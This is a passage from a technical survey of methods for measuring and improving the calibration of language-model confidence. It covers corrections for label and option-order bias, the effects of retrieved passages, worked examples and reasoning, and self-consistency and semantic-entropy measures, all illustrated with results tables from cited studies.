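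This method can fail because it assumes that a lopsided average reflects bias. Suppose 90% of reviews are positive and the model is perfectly calibrated. Its average prediction will then be 0.9 positive and 0.1 negative. If the model gives a review 0.8 for positive, dividing by the average yields $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$ and $0.2/0.1 = 2$, or 0.31 and 0.69 after normalizing. The method has changed the answer to negative, although such a review has an 80% chance of being positive.

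A partial correction reduces the damage. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe software that reads decisions from label probabilities and raises the average to the power 0.75 before dividing by it. They warn that accuracy still falls when one label is much more common than the others. In the review example, the partial correction gives 0.43 and 0.57, so the answer still changes.

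Batch Calibration's gains were also much smaller without examples in the prompt. The smaller PaLM 2 model's average accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 64.1%, and its accuracy fell on several tasks. The largest fall was from 85.7% to 67.9%, though that test has only 56 questions, so the difference is ten answers. In a separate comparison with one example per class in the prompt, using labelled data to fit the strength of the correction raised accuracy on the 56-question test from 75.0% to 83.9%, but raised the average over all tasks by only one point.

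### Preferring a letter or a position

In a multiple-choice question, where the labels are usually letters, a model may prefer the letter A or whichever option comes first. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated these preferences by asking each question twice. To test letters, they kept the options in place and reversed the letters, so that the first option was labeled D. To test position, they reversed the options together with their letters. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 24% of its answers in the letter test and 31% in the position test.

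Other papers find that the letter matters more, according to the review of the dispute in *GYROval* (2026). The direction of the bias also varies between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that tokenizing the space before the answer letter together with the letter affected results more than shuffling the options did.

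One can deal with both preferences by asking the question in several orders and averaging. With $K$ options, $K$ rotations of the list put each option in each position once. Zhang and colleagues average the logarithms of an option's $K$ probabilities, which amounts to taking their geometric mean, and then normalize over the options. If $q_t(i)$ is the probability of option $i$ in rotation $t$, the result is

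$$P(i) = \frac{\left(\prod_{t=1}^{K} q_t(i)\right)^{1/K}}{\sum_{j} \left(\prod_{t=1}^{K} q_t(j)\right)^{1/K}}.$$

To see why this works, suppose an option's score before normalization is $c_i + b_j$, where $c_i$ depends on its content and $b_j$ on its position. Across all the rotations, each option gets every $b_j$ once, so the $b_j$ terms add up to the same total for every option, and normalization removes it. Averaging the probabilities themselves doesn't cancel the bias exactly.

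Suppose a model answering a two-option question gives Paris a probability of 0.8 when it is listed first and 0.4 when it is listed second. Averaging each option's log probabilities over the two orders, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, gives Paris 0.62 and the other option 0.38.

The bias isn't purely additive. On two tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed 33% of answers, averaged over 11 models. Reversal still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on the other after averaging over rotations of the list.

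Using every rotation of the $K$ options takes $K$ calls per question, but using every order takes $K!$, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. As a baseline in *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) took a majority vote over orders, and for five-option questions they tried only 24 of the 120. Their own method requires training because it changes the model's internals so that order can't affect the answer.

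Some methods use fewer calls. Wei and colleagues use two, one with the original order and one with the reverse, and multiply each option's two probabilities. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points on six datasets. However, the product is a poor measure of confidence because it treats the two calls as independent evidence. In the Paris example, it normalizes to 0.73 instead of 0.62. Zhang and colleagues stop running rotations once one option is far enough ahead. For one model, this needed 10.6 of 18 rotations on one task and 9.0 of 20 on another, while keeping the estimated rate of changed decisions below 1%. With a second model, the method didn't meet that target on either task.

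Another method, PriDe, estimates the letter preference by reordering the options in a small sample of questions, then divides that preference out of the answer probabilities for the rest. Rotating the options in 5% of four-option questions takes an average of 1.15 calls per question across the whole set. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) compared PriDe with the two-call product on 41 open models. Before correction, accuracy could vary by 16.7 points depending on which letter held all the correct answers. PriDe reduced this gap to 9.6 points, and the two-call product reduced it to 8.2.

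PriDe barely reduced the number of answers that changed with the order of the options, whereas the two-call product reduced it by about a third. The two-call product also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. Agreement across orders is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the correct answer to every MMLU question under A, then under B, C and D. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points, with the models' extended reasoning modes turned off.

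| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The bias is smaller in most large models, but it hasn't disappeared. Examples in the prompt can still make it much worse, as they did for GPT-3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually reduces the bias in English, but the gap can remain large in other languages, at 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no bias in its extended reasoning mode, which uses many more tokens.

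These differences in accuracy may not reflect changes in individual answers, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others. The bias may not show up in a benchmark score at all. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided option D, yet a single run with correct answers balanced across the options gave nearly the same score as an average over four answer positions.

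Correcting label probabilities also requires a model that returns them. When a hosted model returns only text, reordering the options is the only workable remedy, according to *GYROval*. One can still count how often each option wins, but this gives a vote share rather than a probability.

### The effect on confidence

Most of these papers evaluate the corrections by accuracy. The formula gives some reason to doubt that the corrections improve confidence much. In the contextual calibration example, the correction changed the model's answer from "Positive" to "Negative", but its confidence barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.61.

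Suppose the model is overconfident about both labels. Removing label bias with the same content-free probabilities lowers a confidence of 0.90 in "Positive" to 0.79 but raises a confidence of 0.90 in "Negative" to 0.95, because it shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's) by the same amount on every question. Temperature scaling lowers both confidences because it shrinks the log-odds toward zero.

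Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct measurements. They tested instruction-trained models on sorting banking requests into 20 types and newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and on detecting prompt injections (text meant to override a model's instructions). They averaged the results over 11 models for the first two tasks and eight for the third.

| | Banking | Newsgroups | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
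| Accuracy, uncorrected | 0.665 | 0.609 | 0.720 |
| Accuracy, rotations and label correction | 0.752 | 0.675 | 0.762 |
| Calibration error, uncorrected | 0.251 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
| Calibration error, rotations and label correction | 0.223 | 0.285 | 0.170 |
| Calibration error, with temperature scaling added | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

Calibration error fell slightly on two tasks and rose on the third, although the increase in accuracy should have lowered it more. On banking requests, accuracy rose by 8.7 points, which would have reduced an overconfident model's error by about 0.087 if its confidence had stayed the same. The error fell by only 0.028. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen from about 0.92 to 0.97 on banking requests and from about 0.89 to 0.96 on newsgroup posts, where the rise was enough to cancel the whole benefit of the higher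 accuracy.

Temperature scaling, which Zhang and colleagues recommend fitting on 100 to 500 labelled examples, reduced the error far more. They didn't report temperature scaling on its own, so we can't tell whether the rotations helped it. They also call their report early work. Still, making 20 calls per question raised accuracy by several points on the banking and newsgroup tasks but barely improved calibration.

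## Adding evidence, examples or reasoning to the prompt

Retrieved passages, worked examples and written reasoning can give the model new information about the question, which correcting for label bias does not, so they may raise accuracy much more. They also change confidence, often by a different amount than accuracy, so they can make calibration better or worse.

### Retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt. If a passage contains the answer, the model can copy it, which raises both accuracy and confidence. An off-topic or wrong passage doesn't make a correct answer more likely, but the model may still take its answer from the passage and assign it high confidence.

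*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied the passages while keeping the questions the same. The questions were simple factual ones that a single passage can answer. The unhelpful passages resembled the question in wording or meaning, which makes them harder to ignore than random text. The table gives Brier scores for agreement among 16 samples and for stated confidence, with a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones.

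| Passages in the prompt | English: agreement | English: stated | Chinese: agreement | Chinese: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| Five helpful, five unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| One helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

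Adding one helpful passage to the prompt greatly improved the Brier score for agreement, even when the other 19 passages were unhelpful. Much of the improvement came from higher accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's answers were correct 41.1% of the time without passages and 86.3% of the time when one of ten passages was helpful.

With ten unhelpful passages, 16.8% of that model's answers were correct. It also refused to answer 36% of the questions, and it refused about the same share of the questions it could answer without any passages. Zhou and colleagues found that the models became strongly overconfident in the answers they did give.

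On English questions, the Brier score for the model's stated confidences improved from 0.445 to 0.139 when all the passages were unhelpful, although the same passages made another measure of confidence worse. This improvement is harder to interpret. The scores leave out refusals, so the model may have skipped the questions on which it would have been most overconfident. It may also have stated lower confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

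In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt containing only the correct passage with one that added two passages of a single type: irrelevant, on the same topic but without the answer, or supporting a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the added passages. The two models in this comparison each had eight billion parameters and stated their confidence after reasoning step by step.

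Passages supporting a wrong answer did the most damage. ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other, while average confidence barely changed. The models picked a side and were as confident as if nothing had contradicted it. Irrelevant passages raised average confidence, and AUROC fell by 8.6% and 15.7%. (The paper uses percentages for absolute changes in some places and relative changes in others, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.)

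Four models given three passages from ordinary Wikipedia searches had average ECEs between 0.41 and 0.58, which is very poor calibration. The models weren't also tested without passages, so it's unclear how much of the error came from retrieval.

Irrelevant text can lower confidence as well as raise it. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval-augmented models, added ten random documents to the ten the search had found. On two of three test sets, both accuracy and certainty fell for most retrieval methods. On the third, where the models already did well, the extra documents had no effect. Confidence should fall when accuracy does, although the fall may be too small.

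The effect also depends on the model. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), which tested models on medical questions, a document containing the answer lowered the calibration error of Phi and Qwen models, and unrelated documents raised it. Llama models were less predictable. The 70-billion-parameter version became less accurate when given a document containing the answer, and the 8-billion-parameter version became more accurate when given unrelated ones.

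Relevant text can also raise a model's confidence in answers it would get right anyway. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) looked only at questions that a model answered correctly both with and without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This rise is an improvement for correct answers but would be harmful for wrong ones, which the comparison leaves out.

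One remedy that requires no training is to tell the model how to treat bad passages. Liu and colleagues' prompt told models to ignore irrelevant passages, and to rely on their own knowledge if the passages conflicted or none of them helped. On questions with a mixture of passage types, this lowered average ECE for all four models, for example from 0.411 to 0.314 for Llama-3.1-8B. But AUROC fell for three of the four, in the worst case from 0.654 to 0.571. The prompt mostly made the models less confident, without making them better at telling which answers were wrong. Training on about 2,000 examples that followed the rules improved both measures for all four models.

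Changing the confidence measure doesn't solve the problem either. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five constraints on how uncertainty should change when retrieved documents are added to the prompt. None of the existing measures tested in the paper satisfied all five.

### Worked examples

Worked examples show the model what the task is and what an answer should look like. They usually raise accuracy, though a single example can lower it through label bias, as it did on four test sets in *Calibrate Before Use*. Examples also change the probabilities of the answer tokens, but not necessarily in line with accuracy.

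*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects in LLaMA models, using the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. The table gives ECE for the 30-billion-parameter version, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test set | No examples | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.261 (37.0%) | 0.043 (83.0%) | 0.049 (82.1%) | 0.047 (85.5%) |
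| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.083 (60.7%) | 0.163 (93.0%) | 0.112 (96.4%) | 0.080 (96.4%) |
| CB (inference between texts) | 0.069 (50.0%) | 0.312 (69.6%) | 0.192 (81.4%) | 0.181 (79.6%) |
| Commonsense QA | 0.048 (35.6%) | 0.232 (58.9%) | 0.283 (64.4%) | 0.289 (65.3%) |
| OpenBookQA | 0.036 (38.6%) | 0.231 (56.1%) | 0.206 (64.8%) | 0.191 (66.2%) |

Adding one example to the prompt raised ECE on six of the eight test sets in the full experiment, including four of the five shown here. Adding more examples then usually lowered it, but four of the seven sets with results for eight examples still had a higher ECE than with no examples.

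The low starting ECE values are unimpressive, since a model can have a low ECE while doing little better than guessing. On Commonsense QA and OpenBookQA, the examples also included written explanations, so some of the increase may come from reasoning rather than the number of examples.

Some of the miscalibration was underconfidence. With one example, the model was right on 93.0% of film reviews. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163. The other 0.093 or more must be underconfidence. The example had taught the model to answer correctly, but its confidence had not risen to match its accuracy.

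The variety of examples matters as well as their number. For the seven-billion-parameter model on film reviews, going from one example to eight different ones lowered ECE from 0.098 to 0.064. Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of filling the prompt by repeating one example, and these raised ECE to 0.111 and 0.219.

They also found that temperature scaling worked poorly on these answers. On film reviews, fitting a separate temperature for each prompt lowered the average ECE of LLaMA-2-7B only from 0.099 to 0.077. Fitting a curve and then replacing each confidence with the average for its bin lowered it to 0.010, though ECE alone doesn't show how much discrimination this method kept. Anyone who fits a temperature should use the same prompt for fitting as in practice, and shouldn't assume that temperature scaling will be enough.

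These models are old and were not trained to follow instructions, so the exact pattern may not hold for current models. The examples may also matter more for some confidence measures than others. Kadavath and colleagues needed them to get useful values from P(True).

If the prompt asks the model to state its confidence, the examples can include confidences too. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gave GPT-3 between one and 50 arithmetic examples with stated probabilities. Calibration was visibly poor with only a few examples and began to improve at about 25. With 50, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as versions fine-tuned on more than 2,500 examples. Each confidence was an average of the model's five most likely tokens, weighted by probability, so the experiment needed more than black-box access.

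Three examples have much less effect. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, adding them to the prompt slightly improved the Brier scores of stated confidence for three recent models on grade-school mathematics, but worsened all three models' scores on trivia. For Qwen3-8B, the score went from 0.0455 to 0.0429 on mathematics and from 0.246 to 0.272 on trivia.

A model may also copy the confidence scores in the examples. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) had to discard many responses from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model because it had copied its confidence from one of the examples. Varying the scores in the examples makes the copied scores less uniform, but they still don't reflect how likely the current answer is to be correct.

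*REHEARSE* (2025) has the model answer a series of questions, state its confidence in each answer and receive a score from a proper scoring rule. This history then goes into the prompt before new questions. The model could learn from it that answers it gives with 0.95 confidence are often wrong, which ordinary examples don't show. Scoring still requires knowing the correct answers to the initial questions.

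### Reasoning before the answer

Some studies find that reasoning makes models overconfident, while others find that reasoning models are better calibrated. The studies measure different kinds of confidence and make different comparisons, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict.

Suppose a model writes some reasoning $r$ about question $x$ and then chooses answer $y$. The model's overall probability for that answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

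$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r).$$

The token probability at the end of one response is only $P(y \mid x, r)$. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be B", the probability of B will be near 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound. A model might argue for B in 60% of its responses and for C in 40%, and assign its chosen letter a probability of 0.99 every time. Its overall probability for B is then about 0.6, which can't be estimated from a single response.

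Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how step-by-step reasoning affects calibration on MMLU. Seven models answered each question both directly and after reasoning, and their confidence was the probability of the chosen letter. Reasoning raised accuracy, but it also raised every model's confidence, more on wrong answers than on right ones. ECE rose for five models (from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B) and fell for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o (from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o).

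The two improvements came from changes in accuracy. When Fu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times, so that accuracy couldn't change, ECE rose for all seven models. It rose from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence in an answer even when it contradicts that answer. In one response, a model listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom of anaphylaxis, then chose it as the option that is not a symptom. The answer was right, and the model assigned it a probability about ten percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

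Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, got a more favourable result with stated confidence. They compared six reasoning models, trained to write long reasoning with checks and changes of direction, with ordinary versions of the same four base models. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The tables give identical figures for two of the six models throughout, which looks like a copying error, so the count may be less reliable.

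Accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On one set of factual questions, the GLM reasoning model was right less often than the ordinary one (57.0% against 64.0%), but it had a better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a better AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The ordinary models in this comparison also reasoned step by step, so it tests one style of reasoning against another, whereas Fu and colleagues tested reasoning against a direct answer. When Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at different points, the ordinary ones had their best Brier scores on that set of factual questions before they had written any reasoning, while the reasoning models improved as they went on. Both papers' results show that ordinary step-by-step reasoning can hurt calibration.

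To find out which part of the longer reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it state its confidence again. These are the results on trivia questions:

| Reasoning left in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
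| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the reasoning went directly to the answer without considering alternatives, ECE was no better than with no reasoning. This makes sense because a one-sided argument contains no sign that the answer might be wrong, whereas one that considers and rejects an alternative shows how plausible the alternative was. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking of answers, so those phrases seem to lower overall confidence more than they identify errors.

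Ordinary models can imitate this style from examples. When GLM-4-32B was given three of the reasoning model's responses as examples, its ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029, its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, and its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.0%. Two other models also improved on all calibration measures, but by less, and their accuracy fell by two to three points on some of the tests. This is probably the most useful result here for someone who can only change the prompt, though the responses are much longer.

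Making the reasoning models keep thinking after they had finished didn't reliably improve their calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. The models had the unusual task of judging how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, while models that could search for evidence got 89.3%. A search may find the experts' own assessment, which reasoning alone can't supply, so the gap would probably be smaller on questions that require reasoning.

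The hedges in a model's reasoning may not reflect its internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how decisive each reasoning step sounded and compared this with confidence estimates from the model's hidden states, its token probabilities and repeated sampling. A step's faithfulness is $1 - |D - C|$, where $D$ is decisiveness and $C$ is internal confidence.

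Training Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning made its answers to graduate-level science questions sound much less sure, lowering their average decisiveness from 0.804 to 0.463. Its confidence, measured from its hidden states, rose slightly from 0.841 to 0.888. Prompts that ask for more faithful wording had helped ordinary models in earlier work. With reasoning models, they raised accuracy but left faithfulness about the same.

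This doesn't contradict the better calibration of stated confidence, because faithfulness measures how well the wording matches internal confidence, not correctness. On a set of very hard questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 11.2% of the time. Its hidden-state confidence averaged 0.820 and its decisiveness 0.545. More decisive wording would have been more faithful but even further from the model's accuracy. This comparison is rough because decisiveness describes the reasoning steps and isn't a probability that the final answer is right. The internal estimates also differed from each other, and Gani and colleagues advise against relying on any one of them.

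When a model reasons before answering and only one response is sampled, its stated confidence is therefore a better choice than the probability of the final letter. The stated confidence still needs checking, since even the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

### Testing with bad material

Average calibration error over ordinary questions can hide a much larger error on questions where the search finds nothing useful. Suppose a search finds a useful passage for 80% of questions, and the model answers these with confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. For the other 20%, the search finds nothing useful, and the model is right 30% of the time but still has confidence 0.9. Overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$, so ECE is 0.12, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.60 on the questions without a useful passage.

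A practical test measures confidence separately on questions where the added material is wrong or irrelevant. For retrieval, one can take questions with known answers and run each with no passage, a correct passage, an irrelevant passage, and a passage that supports a wrong answer. If accuracy falls from one version to another, confidence should fall by about the same amount. Refusals should be counted separately, because leaving them out changes which questions the score covers.

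Researchers can change the confidences shown in worked examples and see whether the model's stated confidences follow them. To test the effect of reasoning, they can insert a fluent argument for a wrong option and check whether confidence rises as much as it does after a sound argument. If the rise is as large, the confidence mostly measures how persuasive the preceding text is.

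## Sampling several answers and counting agreement

A single response doesn't show how often the model would have given a different answer, which is why self-consistency uses several. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Send the same prompt $k$ times at a sampling temperature above zero, so that the answers can differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and group the answers that mean the same thing.
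3. Return the answer of the largest group, with that group's share of the samples as the confidence.

If group $c$ contains $n_c$ of the $k$ samples, the confidence is

$$\text{conf} = \max_c \frac{n_c}{k}.$$

The majority answer may differ from what a single response would have given, so this method can change accuracy as well as confidence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoid this by taking one extra sample at a temperature of 0.1 as the model's answer and using the other samples only to measure uncertainty.

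The sampling temperature affects the confidence. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, draw 40 samples at a temperature of 0.4, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 at 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first will make up about 60% of the samples at temperature 1, but about 73% at 0.4. A share of 0.7 therefore corresponds to different model probabilities at different temperatures, which is why Lamb and colleagues could improve calibration by fitting the temperature on labelled examples.

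### Grouping answers by meaning

For numbers and option letters, a program can extract the final answer and look for exact matches. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) first puts numbers in a standard format, so that 26 and 26.00 count as the same answer. Exact matching works badly for sentences, because it would put "Paris" and "It's Paris" in different groups.

Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They judge this in the context of the question, because the word "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need between 9 and 45 comparisons, with up to two entailment checks each. Checking only the first member assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then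 A matches C. Entailment models don't guarantee this, so the order of the answers could change the groups.

An entailment model can be small, and one that Farquhar and colleagues tried has 1.5 billion parameters. But they chose GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, to assess entailment because its decisions agreed well with those of human raters. For non-mathematical questions, Nakkiran and colleagues use a 14-billion-parameter model to extract a short answer from each sentence, then decide whether pairs such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are equivalent.

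Someone who only wants the confidence in one response can count how many samples match it instead of grouping all the samples. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) recommends this because it takes less computation than measuring the spread over all groups.

A grouping error changes the confidence. A Llama 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and in three samples it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so Farquhar and colleagues' method put the two answers in separate groups. The largest group's share was therefore 0.67, even though all three answers were compatible and the reference answer was just "1998".

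Wrongly merging two groups makes the confidence too high. The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutation called KRAS G12C, but a model may answer G12D in some samples. If it gives each answer five times and the judge overlooks the last letter, the confidence will be 1.0 instead of 0.5. Extracting the answers from the responses can also fail. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a four-option test until the analysis excluded responses that matched none of the options.

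### Agreement, entropy and the gap

The largest group's share says nothing about how the other samples are distributed. Lyu and colleagues compare it with two measures that do. If $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_m$ are the shares of the $m$ distinct answers, the three measures are

$$\text{Agreement} = p_1, \qquad \text{Gap} = p_1 - p_2, \qquad \text{Entropy-based} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i}{\log m}.$$

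The fraction in the third measure is the entropy of the answers, divided by the largest value it could have with $m$ answers. All three measures run from 0 to 1, with 1 for complete agreement. (The entropy formula is undefined when there is only one distinct answer, but 1 is the natural value.)

Suppose ten samples split 6, 3, 1 on one question and 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 on another. The table also gives the plain entropy, using natural logarithms, and the chance that two randomly chosen samples match. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) lists one minus this chance as an uncertainty score called the variation ratio.

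| Measure | 6, 3, 1 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Entropy-based confidence | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Chance that two samples match | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Plain entropy (higher means less certain) | 0.90 | 1.23 |

The two questions have equal agreement. The second gets higher confidence from the gap because no other answer is nearly as common as its leading one, but it is less certain by plain entropy because its samples are more scattered. Dividing the entropy by $\log m$ reverses that order. We can't tell from the formulas which question the model is more likely to have answered correctly, so we have to test the measures on questions with known answers.

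Lyu and colleagues did this on nine datasets covering math word problems, multi-step questions, planning and family relationships. The table gives average Brier scores for some of their models. The last column gives the best score from the other methods tested on each model. Those methods were stated confidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answer probability for the open models, and both of these plus P(True) for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

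| Model | Agreement | Entropy-based | Gap | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned with human feedback | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

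Agreement did best for Codex and nearly all the open models. The other two measures did better for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the differences for GPT-4 were tiny. The best measure also depended on the task. The entropy-based measure was best on family relationships for every model, and agreement was best on planning for all but one model.

Lyu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback explains the difference between models. The last two Olmo rows fit that idea, but no other pair tests it. The formulas may explain why this training would matter. If agreement is already calibrated, a model whose answers split 6 to 4 is right 60% of the time, but its gap is only 0.2, which is far too low. Lower numbers help mainly when agreement is overconfident, as it often is after this kind of training. For the last Olmo model, though, all three measures scored worse than the 0.25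 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score.

They also found better Brier scores in larger models, and in large models that explained their reasoning before answering. Both changes also raise accuracy, which can improve the Brier score even when calibration stays the same or worsens.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues use plain entropy over the groups to look for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For a question $x$, the semantic entropy is

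$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x),$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of meaning group $c$. With access to token probabilities, they estimate it from length-corrected sums over each group, as Lamb and colleagues do. Without access, they use each group's share of the samples, and report that this works about as well.

In a test on six models and five datasets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. An entropy that treated every wording as a separate answer reached 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning raised the AUROC by about 0.10. P(True) reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states reached 0.687. The AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

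This result concerns discrimination, and semantic entropy can't be read as a probability of being correct. With ten samples, it ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, when they all differ. It is also computed for the question rather than for a particular answer, so if the samples split 6 to 4, the entropy is 0.67 whether the system returns the majority or the minority answer. Converting entropy into a confidence requires labelled examples, which can be used, for instance, to fit a curve from entropy to observed accuracy.

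Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and measured the entropy of the three answers and the original claim together. The average entropy across a claim's questions detected false claims better than P(True) or simply asking the model whether the claim was true.

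### Why agreement should track correctness

It isn't obvious why a model trained to predict text should give the right answer in about 70% of samples on questions it gets right 70% of the time. The explanation outlined earlier is that miscalibration would make the model worse at predicting text, so training should remove it. Nakkiran and colleagues make this argument in three steps.

The first step is a theorem that a model's confidence in its most likely meaning for a question is perfectly calibrated exactly when no change of a certain form would lower the model's average log loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Such a change multiplies the probability of every string with that meaning by $e^{\tau(\pi)}$, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for that meaning, and $\tau$ can be any function that assigns a number between −1 and 1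 to each confidence level.

In the earlier example, a model put 0.7 on its top meaning for questions where it was right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of all those strings by about 0.64 and rescaling moves the total from 0.7 to 0.6. The average log loss per question then falls by

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) + (0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.696 - 0.673 = 0.023.$$

The second step is an assumption that training finds such improvements when they are easy to learn, and the third concerns when they are easy to learn. A language model can only change the probability of an answer one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities of openings such as "It's" and "The capital" according to how often each one leads to "Paris". At every point in the answer, it therefore has to estimate how likely the finished answer is to have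 the top meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the new token probabilities from these estimates and the original probabilities, but they don't prove that training would find that circuit.

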